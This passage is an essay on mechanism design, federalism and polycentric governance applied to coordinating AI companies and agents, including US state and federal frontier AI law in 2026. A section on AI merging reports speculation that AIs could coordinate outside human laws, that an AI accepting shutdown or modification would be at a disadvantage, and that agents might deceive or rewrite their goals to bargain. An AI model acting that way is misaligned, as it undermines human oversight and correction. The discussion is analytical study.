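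The board can't simply return the owners' $5,000 to them, because they could then gain by misreporting their scores. If it returned the money in equal shares, the top-floor owner could raise her score for the lift from 4 to 8. The boiler would still win, by 20 to 19, but the ground-floor owner's payment would rise from $4,000 to $8,000, and each rebate would rise from about $1,667 to $3,000. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no payment scheme can always select the best option, always reward honesty and always balance its budget. Some schemes run short of money instead. If a seller values a machine at 4 and a buyer values it at 6, the mechanism charges the buyer 4 and pays the seller 6, and someone else must supply the other 2.

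Collusion is a more serious weakness. If the top- and middle-floor owners both report 100 for the lift, it wins and neither pays anything, because either report alone would have been enough. The ground-floor owner loses 9. The scheme also measures preferences in dollars, so among AI companies it would favour the richest. The authority must also already have enough power to collect the payments.

A lottery can elicit honest reports without payments. Each unit names its favourite option, and the authority draws one ballot at random and adopts it. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the unit that cast it gets the option it named, so no unit has a reason to lie. Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more options, any strategy-proof rule that uses chance amounts to choosing a dictator at random, provided the rule never selects an option when every unit prefers another. Some units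 may have better odds of being chosen than others.

With honest ballots, the lottery never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice, even if everyone would be better off with it. Suppose two companies each value their own proposal at 10, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 8. If both vote honestly, each expects 5. They could agree to name the compromise and get 8 each, but a company that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it expects 9. So they need some way to see each other's ballots or enforce the deal. Once companies can bargain over ballots, a company may also gain by starting from an extreme position and trading concessions.

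### Checking the reports

All these devices are designed for an authority that can learn what the units want only from the units' own reports. But an auditor can check some of what a company reports. If the company says that a limit on training runs would cost it $50 million, the auditor can look at its orders and computing bills, though it is harder to find out how much the company wants to avoid a catastrophe.

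Companies may also refuse to show their books to an outsider. *Auditor in a box*, an essay on third-party auditing, discusses replacing the outsider with a trusted computer, for example when one AI company wants to verify that another is not training models. The essay describes secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that lets parties who distrust each other jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs. The seven members could then count their ballots without seeing each other's, which would make it harder for them to judge when lying would help them. But the cryptography guarantees only that the calculation is correct. A false ranking would be counted like any other, so somebody still has to check the inputs against the facts.

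### Would rational agents merge?

An authority that knows what its units want must also be able to act on it. The cryptographer Wei Dai, in *trade or merge?* (2008), compared two ways for corporations to cooperate. Corporations that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise when the people running a firm serve themselves instead of its owners. Dai suggested that two AIs would face the same choice and might find merging much more attractive.

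*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* draws two conclusions from this idea. AIs that can merge their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on sharing the protection of such laws. And an AI that lets people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage. A reader replied that coordination might be harder for AIs than for people, because a program that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break agreements easily, while a person has one body and can't easily hide from punishment. Both views are speculative and offered without evidence about actual systems.

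The question came up again in 2025 in the comments on Ngo's proposal for a theory of agency, in which Alice and Bob try to merge into one agent but disagree over cake. A critic defended the standard view that the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities.

1. Two rational agents will not settle for a merger if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
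2. Any merger that passes this test maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which sum.
3. An agent that maximises such a sum is an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Rational agents that merge will therefore become a single expected-utility maximiser.

The critic left the weights to bargaining, and Ngo did not dispute the mathematics. He asked the critic to imagine the two of them merging, say in a marriage. If each spouse makes some of the decisions and they don't always have time to talk, some of their actions will conflict, which is inefficient. It would be efficient for one spouse to decide everything and give due weight to what the other wants. But the other would object, because a spouse with that much power has little reason to keep doing so. Ngo concluded that each will want to keep some power even if that is less efficient, just as countries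 put up with the inefficiencies of democratic competition.

This is an objection to the first premise, which assumes that every conceivable merger is available. Suppose that Alice and Bob get 8 each if they share control, and 10 each if one of them decides everything and keeps the bargain. A decider who breaks the bargain gets 14 and leaves the other with nothing. Without enforcement, both can see that the decider will break it. Tossing a coin to choose the decider is worth only 7 to each of them, so they share control and give up the extra 4 between them. If cheating carried a penalty of more than 4, the efficient merger would be available again and the critic would be right. The disagreement is therefore about enforcement, and it could be resolved differently for AI systems than for spouses.

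### A successor built under joint supervision

If neither party can trust the other with the power, they could give it to a third party. Dai, who also commented on Ngo's post, proposed doing this through secure joint construction. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists the July 2009 post in which he named the idea and credited it to Tim Freeman. In Freeman's version, agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs a certain program. Both watch while a new machine is built to run that program, and A then hands its resources to the machine and shuts down. In Dai's version, the two agree on the program beforehand and B also hands over its resources and shuts down, so neither is left to take the power back. Another writer suggested that they transfer the resources gradually, so that any deviation by one side helps the other.

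Dai conjectured that merging like this makes possible exactly the same agreements as letting the agents read each other's source code. Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate without merging. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other's program is identical and defects if it isn't, and neither gains by submitting anything else. Readers of the post worked out that the conjecture holds if the merged machine can choose both agents' actions jointly at random. Either method then allows any outcome that gives each agent, on average, at least what it could have guaranteed itself alone. Agents that read each other's code can run a fair lottery without a trusted source of randomness. Each picks a whole number below n, and both programs use the remainder when the sum is divided by n. If one agent picks at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other picks.

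One of Ngo's two objections was that the procedure helps only if the program contains an explicit utility function that the two sides can read and combine. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the two sides can watch every step of its construction and still not know what it will do with their resources. Today's AI agents run on networks of this kind, so the objection applies to any near-term use of the idea.

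His other objection is that an agent can change its goals in order to bargain better. Suppose A claims that it gets very angry if it doesn't get cake. The claim may start as a lie, but A could then rebuild itself so that it really does get angry, and the inspection would confirm it. Or suppose Alice and Bob each value cake at the square root of the amount, and their successor maximizes the sum of the utilities it finds in their code. If Alice first doubles every number in her utility function, she gets four fifths of the cake instead of half, and the doubling doesn't alter any choice she would make on her own. A careful designer would put the two functions on a common scale before adding them, but rescaling wouldn't detect an agent that had really made itself angry.

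The reply was that the two sides should look for each other's original goals, for instance in records of how each AI was trained, and that a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess. Ngo doubted this because an agent's ability to deceive tends to grow along with its rivals' ability to detect deception, and because it is hard to tell a sincere change of goals from better concealment. He added that his objection holds unless agents can identify each other's goals this well, in which case they would not need the procedure.

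That last step goes too far. Knowing exactly what Bob wants doesn't stop him from taking everything once he has the power, which joint construction was also meant to prevent. A merger needs both honest information about goals and a transfer of power that nobody can reverse. Joint construction is a plausible way to secure the transfer, but a poor way to get honest information. Another commenter hoped that AIs could learn to reveal their internals verifiably if the other side did the same. The commenter compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union are said to have left some of each other's spies alone because a spy could report that a feared attack was not happening.

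### Coalitional agency

Ngo's alternative is coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and each of those consists of still smaller ones. Agents that join forces would keep separate utilities and bargain over a decision procedure, since they can't foresee every decision the group will face. The procedure should make following it each member's best option. Ngo's examples include giving each member its own type of decision to make, picking a member at random to make each decision, and voting between two options.

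He also mentions the familiar way to share a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Even this method is not strategy-proof, which shows how demanding the requirement is. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, and Alice, who cuts, likes both equally but knows that Bob cares only for chocolate. She can cut a piece containing 51 per cent of the chocolate and nothing else. Bob takes it, and Alice keeps about three quarters of the cake. The method still guarantees each of them half the cake's value, as they judge it, if they play safe, and that may be enough to keep them both in the arrangement.

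Ngo sketches three mechanisms for larger groups. Members bet on a prediction market, whose prices serve as the group's beliefs. They bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns, so they have no reason to bid more than the reward they expect, although one reader pointed out that a member might overbid to mislead the others. They settle their values by vote, for which Ngo favours the random ballot. He conjectures that rational agents bargaining over procedures would often arrive at something similar, and cites Critch's result, in which founders gain or lose influence depending on how accurate their forecasts are. This result gives the conjecture little support, because Critch's founders know each other's beliefs from the start and so cannot lie about them. Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

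One commenter thought the idea added nothing to ordinary individual agency. On this view, a single agent can choose to listen to others by committing to use their answers before it knows what they are. If it then behaves as their coalition would endorse, it is in effect a composite agent, even though it was not built as one. Ngo replied that the same is true of companies, since individuals could in principle make all the same contracts separately, yet it is still useful to talk about a company's personnel policy and the struggles over who writes it. The commenter agreed that companies are worth studying but did not want to define individuals as companies.

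For a coordinating authority, the two descriptions differ in who holds the power, even if the dispute over definitions never ends. An agent that listens by choice may later choose to stop. It is in the same position as the spouse who decides everything, and the commenter's version works only because it assumes the agent will keep its commitment. If a group can't act without its members' votes or bids, the members rely less on anyone's good intentions.

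The comparison between a group and a single mind also has limits. Another reader noted that the parts of an animal live or die together, so evolution strongly favored cooperation among them, while separate animals in a community can succeed at one another's expense. The companies in a standards body are much more like the separate animals.

Ngo and his commenters agreed that simple, legible goals make merging easier. Companies can merge partly because both sides understand the goal of maximising shareholder value. Royal marriages could join two countries, as in the unification of Spain, because the negotiators treated the interests of each country as those of its royal family. Ngo suggested that a dictator could likewise join a small council governing advanced AI more easily than a democracy could, because the dictator only needs a seat. One commenter feared that this advantage would push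 people and AIs to simplify their goals before they understood them. Ngo was more hopeful, because most agents don't want their goals simplified and could coordinate to resist the pressure. But the mergers in his own examples went smoothly because most of the people affected had no say in the negotiations.

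## Leaving some decisions to the units

Alice and Bob's merger would put every decision in one place, whereas a federal design divides decisions between a common authority and its units and protects each side against the other. This shrinks the aggregation problem, because an authority that decides fewer things has fewer disagreements to settle. If each of the three flat owners chooses her own kitchen, the board doesn't have to combine their tastes in kitchens, and no owner has a reason to misreport hers. They still have to decide about the roof together. But letting units decide even a few matters for themselves can lead to a result that every unit would like to change.

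### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) argued that some choices should be left to the individual, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of your neighbours want to decide for you. His formal condition requires only that at least two people each have one pair of options on which their own preference settles the collective ranking. He proved that no aggregation rule can guarantee even this and also satisfy the Pareto condition for every combination of individual rankings.

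His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks that less dangerous. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more, according to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009). Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings as follows.

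| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude decides whether he himself reads the book, "nobody" ranks above "Prude". If Lewd has the same right, "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so the Pareto condition puts "Prude" above "Lewd". The collective ranking is then a circle in which every option loses to another. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't need the independence condition or a fully transitive ranking.

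One response is that Prude's and Lewd's wishes about each other's reading shouldn't count. Economists who evaluate laws normally resist this because, as Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, they assume that any reasonable notion of social welfare conforms to the Pareto principle. Sen thought that someone with liberal values might have to give up the principle.

Ignoring such wishes is harder to defend between states, because what one state does can really harm another. Suppose two neighbouring states are deciding whether to accept a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses. The cautious state wants no laboratory, but would rather host and supervise it than have it badly run across the border. The relaxed state wants the vaccines and would prefer the laboratory to be in the other state, but would host it rather than go without them. These rankings match Prude's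 and Lewd's. If each state controls its own territory, the cautious one refuses and the relaxed one accepts, so the laboratory opens in the relaxed state even though both governments would prefer it in the cautious one.

The two states could do better by agreeing that the cautious one will host the laboratory if the relaxed one promises not to, just as Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd leaves it alone. In this reply to Sen, a right to decide includes the right to trade or waive it. In 1974 Gibbard proposed a rule with waivers built in. Roughly, a person's right lapses if using it would set off a chain of other people's rights and unanimous preferences that leaves him no better off. If Prude uses his right not to read, Lewd will use his own right to read, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude's right therefore lapses. This breaks the circle, and the ranking becomes Prude reading,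 then Lewd reading, then nobody reading.

Trading rights requires each side to keep its promise. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it. Sen objected that enforcing the contract would mean policing what Prude does at home. States can watch each other more easily. If the cautious state closes the laboratory, its neighbour will notice and can open its own. But a deal among fifty states would take far more bargaining, and each might wait for another to make the concession.

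The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights rule out some options before any collective choice begins, rather than forming part of a collective ranking. According to Suzumura, later work that describes rights as the moves each player may make in a game originated with Nozick. This approach removes the contradiction, because nobody has to rank the outcomes, but the laboratory still opens in the wrong state. It is also closer to how federations work, since a constitution gives each government powers to act, and the outcomes depend on how the governments use them.

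### Which matters should go to the centre

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard argument for dividing these powers in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If a public service affects only the unit that provides it, and providing it centrally is no cheaper, then letting each unit choose its own level is at least as efficient as imposing any single level on all of them. This is because a uniform level suits only the units that would have chosen it anyway.

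Suppose two units must each set a safety rule on a scale of strictness. Their ideal rules are 2 and 6, and each unit's loss is the squared distance between its ideal and the rule that applies to it.

| Arrangement | Rule in unit 1 | Rule in unit 2 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit decides | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Common rule halfway | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Common rule chosen by unit 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Common minimum of 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

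The common rule of 4 is 2 away from each unit's ideal, so each unit loses 2² = 4, for a total loss of 8. The rule is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 8 in losses from spillovers, the effects of one unit's decision on others. If the ideals were 3.5 and 4.5, the common rule would still be 4, but the total loss would be only 0.5. In general, if the ideals differ by d, the best common rule causes a total loss of d²/2, so doubling the disagreement quadruples the spillover losses needed to justify the rule. If one unit dominates the centre and imposes its own ideal, the total loss doubles to d².

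The table also shows why the kind of spillover matters. If accidents cross the border because unit 1's rule is too lax, a minimum of 4 may prevent as many of them as a common rule would, at half the cost. If the harm comes from the difference between the rules, as when a manufacturer has to build two versions of a machine, a minimum leaves much of that harm.

Oates assumed that a central government imposes the same rule everywhere. Without that assumption, the central government could set 2 in one unit and 6 in the other and do as well as the units do themselves. He later defended the assumption by arguing that local governments know more about what their residents want, and that political pressures make it hard for a centre to treat units differently. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped the assumption in 2003 and found that centralisation could still go wrong, because each district's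 representatives want spending for their own district at everyone's expense.

Someone also has to value the spillovers, and the units have reasons to misreport them. Unit 2 gains from a common minimum if the accidents are real, so it may exaggerate the danger, while unit 1 may deny it. The European Union's treaties contain a legal version of Oates's test, called subsidiarity. Outside its exclusive powers, the Union should act only if the member states can't sufficiently achieve an aim and the Union can achieve it better. Governments can disagree about how this test applies to almost any proposal.

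### Voting through units

When a matter goes to the centre, the units usually vote on it as units. The result can go against what most of their members want. In the example below, three units of three voters decide on a measure, and each unit casts one vote as most of its voters prefer.

| Unit | Voters in favour | Voters against | Unit's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
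| 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Total | 4 | 5 | Passes by 2 to 1 |

The measure passes with four of nine votes because its supporters win narrowly in two units and have no votes in the third. With five units of five voters, nine votes out of 25 are enough. As the units grow in size and number, the smallest share that can win approaches a quarter. Bush won the American presidential election of 2000 in a similar way, although Gore received about half a million more votes.

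When units differ in size, one vote per unit gives people in small units more influence, but votes in proportion to population can give people in large units too much. Lionel Penrose showed in 1946 that if people vote independently, with even odds either way, the chance that one person's vote decides the result inside a unit falls with the square root of its population. In a unit four times as large, each person is about half as likely to be decisive, so the unit needs only twice the voting power to give everyone equal influence. But people in the same country don't vote independently, so Penrose's formula understates the influence of a large unit whose members tend to agree.

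A double majority counts both units and people. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, most proposals from the European Commission pass if at least 55 per cent of the states (currently 15) vote for them and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy can't block a proposal that the other 24 support, even though they have close to half of the EU's people. When a proposal doesn't come from the Commission or the EU's foreign-policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72 per cent, or 20 states. Some matters, including most taxation and foreign policy, still need unanimity.

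In the nine-voter example, requiring a majority of both units and voters would stop the measure. It would also stop a proposal to ban what the measure allows, because five voters but only one unit would support the ban. The existing rule would survive, so double majorities, like high quotas, help whoever prefers it. The EU's rule also allows cycles among three options, because the 27 states can be divided into three groups, each with at most 12 states and 35 per cent of the population, so that any two groups can outvote the third.

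### What keeps a federation together

Voting rules matter only while the centre and its units respect them. *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast, 2005) describes two dangers, that the centre will overstep its powers and that members won't contribute. Protecting against one can make the other worse, because a centre strong enough to punish members for not contributing may also be strong enough to exploit them.

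Suppose four states share a common defence. Each state can contribute 4 a year, which gives every state, including itself, protection worth 2. If all four contribute, each gains 8 − 4 = 4. A state that withholds its contribution while the others pay gets 6, so every state has an incentive to withhold, but if all do, each gets nothing. A centre can remove this incentive by imposing a fine of more than 2 on any state that withholds.

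Now suppose the centre takes r a year from each state for its own benefit. A state that leaves still gets the protection the others provide but loses the equivalent of k a year. It gets 4 − r if it stays and 6 − k if it leaves, so it stays as long as r is no more than k − 2. If k is below 2, states leave even when the centre takes nothing, and the common defence loses their contributions. If k is 10, the threat of exit no longer stops the centre from taking as much as 8 from each state, which would leave them all worse off than with no common defence.

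De Figueiredo and Weingast's answer is collective resistance. If all four states will stop cooperating as soon as r exceeds an agreed limit, the centre loses by exceeding it, even if any state that left by itself would be worse off. Each state must expect the others to join in, since the centre can punish one that resists alone. A written constitution helps by setting the limit in advance, so that all the states watch for the same violation. Madison expected something like this when he wrote that federal ambition would set off "signals of general alarm" among the states. Resistance can fail because states often disagree about whether the centre has overstepped, and the centre can encourage the disagreement by sharing its gains with some of them.

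### The United States under the Articles of Confederation

Congress had very little power over the thirteen states under the Articles of Confederation, which the states finished ratifying in 1781. Nine states had to approve a request for money, and, as Hamilton complained, Congress could not make any state pay its share.

In October 1781 Congress asked the states for $8 million for the following year. A congressional committee reported in February 1786 that all requests together had brought in about $2.46 million between November 1781 and the end of 1785, less than a third of the 1781 request alone. Payments were also falling, with only about $433,000 arriving in the last fourteen months of that period. In August 1786 Congress asked for a further $3.8 million. According to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, the states paid $663 in response.

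Congress tried to get revenue of its own by proposing a 5 per cent duty on imports. The duty needed the consent of all thirteen states, a rule that protected each state against the centre but also let any one state block a remedy for the centre's weakness. Rhode Island rejected the first version in 1782, and New York effectively blocked a second in 1786 by attaching conditions that Congress would not accept.

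These figures fit the free-riding account, but the states may have had other reasons to pay little. The war had ended in 1783, so the common defence was worth less to them. They also had their own war debts and little coin, and heavy taxation in Massachusetts helped to provoke an armed rebellion in 1786. Nor can free-riding alone explain why the states paid anything. The political scientist Keith Dougherty argued that they contributed when they gained something for themselves, such as soldiers to defend their own territory.

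The Constitution that took effect in 1789 let Congress tax people directly, and concern soon shifted from unpaid bills to the power of the central government. In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. The legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia declared the law unconstitutional, but the northern legislatures rejected their argument, so the states did not resist together, as Madison had expected they would. Voters removed the governing party in 1800, and the law expired the following year. A national election had checked the central government, and the simple model of four states and a centre does not include one.

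### State and federal authority over AI in December 2026

American politicians are now disputing the same division of powers over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). According to *United States*, Tam's overview of frontier safety requirements, federal policy relies largely on voluntary safeguards, including a White House accord with the leading companies, and Congress has not enacted any of the proposals for mandatory ones. Three states have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The table draws on Tam and on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

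| State | Takes effect | Notable requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; registration with the state; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. California may go further, since it published recommendations for more safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

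Congress has so far passed no statute overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC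 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Proposals in Congress have become narrower. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, June 2026). In July the two introduced a separate bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules for minors, for companies that deploy AI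 and for their own purchasing.

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would replace this bar with a federal minimum. State laws more protective than the federal one would stand, and weaker ones would be overridden. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

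Oates's argument gives some support to both sides. The case for leaving decisions to the units assumes that one unit's rules don't affect the others, but both lax and strict rules can. An accident with a frontier model could harm people in every state, so a lax state puts the others at risk. A company that offers one model nationwide has to meet New York's 72-hour deadline even if every other state allows 15 days, and its customers elsewhere share the cost and the benefit.

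The two sides also disagree about which spillover is worse. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a conference on 1 December at which the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. His argument is less persuasive for the frontier laws than for state AI laws in general, since New York's frontier law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Schruers's association has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI, and it is weak evidence of what three transparency laws cost.

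Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, proposed at the same event that states keep responsibility for children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Oates would recommend a similar division. Yet Fiefia's own bill covered the developers of the largest models, and he defends state action by arguing that Congress has not acted. If that is his reason, his case for state authority over catastrophic risk would weaken once Congress passed an adequate law.

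Trahan's floor resembles the common minimum of 4 in the earlier table. It would remove the risk from lax states and leave stricter state laws in place, but companies would still face different rules. It also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. That is easy when comparing deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days, but hard when a state has the shorter deadline and the federal law has the stronger audit, because neither law is stricter on every point. The laws could be compared clause by clause, but companies would then have to meet the stricter version of each clause.

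Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's if a state agency has recognised it as substantially equivalent or stricter. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also breaks state law. The arrangement would spare companies duplicate work while leaving the state agency, not a federal one, to decide whether the federal standard is good enough. Morrison Foerster also expects it to weaken the argument that a future federal law implicitly displaces the state laws.

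States have resisted federal pressure more successfully together than alone. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act replaced the freeze with a narrower bar, although there is no evidence that the letter caused the change. Fiefia's bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent, then failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado, facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect before the new Congress meets in January.

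## Several centres of authority

Congress can settle the American dispute over AI laws if its members agree. A polycentric design, in which several centres decide independently within common rules, has no body with that final authority.

The idea comes from the study of cities. Reformers complained that an American metropolitan area, with its many towns, counties and special districts, had "too many governments and not enough government", and they wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) thought the reformers should first find out how the existing arrangement worked. They called it a polycentric political system, meaning one with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. The centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when competing, make contracts with each other, and have some way to settle their conflicts,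 which has to be checked in each case.

Their main example, in the article that Vincent Ostrom reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), is Los Angeles County. After Lakewood became a city in 1954, the county began selling more public services to cities. A city could, for example, buy a police car on continuous patrol, with its support services, at a set price. For some services, a city could instead hire a neighbouring city or a private firm, or do the work itself. Each city decided how much policing its residents wanted, while the supplier could be as large as was efficient. This answers the complaint that small governments are wasteful, at least for services that a city can measure and buy. The article doesn't claim that polycentric systems always do better than merged ones.

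### Polycentric, federal or ungoverned

A federation has a common authority above its units, even if that authority may act only on some subjects, whereas a polycentric design needs none. For example, two Californian cities could share a fire service by contract without creating a government over both.

Federalism and polycentricity overlap. Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, contrasts polycentric systems with monocentric ones, in which a single office has the ultimate monopoly of legitimate force. He counts federalism with a separation of powers as a kind of polycentric order, since it divides authority among many bodies that can check each other. On this view, the United States is both federal and polycentric. A federation whose centre has taken over the courts and the states' powers would be federal only in name. Several independent standards bodies could form a polycentric system without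 being a federation.

The centres in a polycentric system must also adjust to each other within a general system of rules. Ostrom took this condition from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and admitted that the 1961 article had seriously neglected it. Ten villages that draw water from one river, each under its own headman and with no rules between them, have ten authorities but don't form a polycentric system. Somebody must be able to punish those who break a system's rules, and it is hard to say how that can happen without a centre above the others. The wording of the original definition reflects this difficulty. Tufts University's *Polycentrism* quotes it as including "recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts", where the 1991 reprint has "mediating mechanisms".

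In southern California the mechanism was often a state court. Water strained relations between the cities more than police patrols did. Los Angeles built an aqueduct alone and gave neighbouring areas water only if they joined the city. This provoked enough opposition to block any further project that lacked the neighbours' consent. The cities then negotiated through a league of cities and formed a joint water district, which built an aqueduct from the Colorado River. When they quarrelled over shared groundwater, they sued each other. According to Ostrom and colleagues, informal bargaining like the league's works only when the parties nearly all agree, because each public body has to ratify the result. Each body therefore has something like the veto Rhode Island used to stop the import duty. The cities also had a state legislature and state courts above them, so their success is weak evidence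 that centres can manage without a higher authority, as sovereign states largely must.

### Elinor Ostrom's design principles

Elinor Ostrom, who was married to Vincent, studied groups that manage shared resources with less help from a government. Fisheries, forests and irrigation water are hard to fence off, and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that the users of such resources could not organise themselves, so only private ownership or state control would prevent overuse. Researchers at Indiana University, where Ostrom worked, built a database of communities that had organised themselves. Those that had lasted a long time had no specific rules in common, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom listed eight general features they seemed to share.

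Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the list against 91 later studies. They also coded 77 cases, recording whether management had succeeded and which features were present. They split three of the principles into two parts each. Each row of the table leaves out cases with too little information.

| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
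|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules of use fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help to change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
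| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Cheap local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Outside governments respect the group's right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Several nested layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common among the successes. The difference is especially large for monitors who answer to the users. In Nepal's Jylachitti forest, for example, the users hired two guards, and every household helped pay them. In Dhulkhel forest, the local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much timber there. Nested layers, the principle closest to polycentric design, have the weakest support. Two thirds of the failures also had them, and the association falls just short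 of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

These counts don't prove that the features cause success. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Researchers also choose which communities to write about, and one who knows that a fishery has survived may look harder for the features that are supposed to explain its survival. Cox and colleagues, like Ostrom, worked at Indiana University, and she commented on their manuscript. To limit bias, they followed each study's conclusions wherever these differed from their own impressions.

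Most of the criticism they found was theoretical. Some authors thought that the list contains symptoms of cooperation rather than its causes. A researcher in Zimbabwe reported that villagers would rather spend time reaching a consensus than impose penalties. Others argued that a community can sustain such rules only if its members are vulnerable to one another. This last argument fits the evidence that irrigation communities with closer links to towns and markets tended to cooperate less, perhaps because a farmer who can earn a living elsewhere has less to fear from his neighbours.

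### When one failure harms everyone

Penalties that rise with repeated offences make sense when the group can survive the first offence. A farmer who takes water out of turn does limited damage, so his neighbours can fine him a little the first time and more the next. Such penalties are a poor defence against a laboratory that might release a dangerous virus, because the first release could kill the people responsible for imposing them.

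Having several centres can reduce or increase risk, depending on the kind of harm. Suppose that each of ten centres has a 5 per cent chance of failing this year, independently of the others. If each runs a well and the region needs only one of the wells, the chance that the region runs out of water is about one in ten trillion. If each runs a virus laboratory and one leak is enough to harm the whole region, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With a single centre, the chance would be 5 per cent in both cases. A single laboratory may be less careful than ten that watch each other, but the region would be safer with ten only if the single laboratory were more than about eight times as likely to leak as each of the ten.

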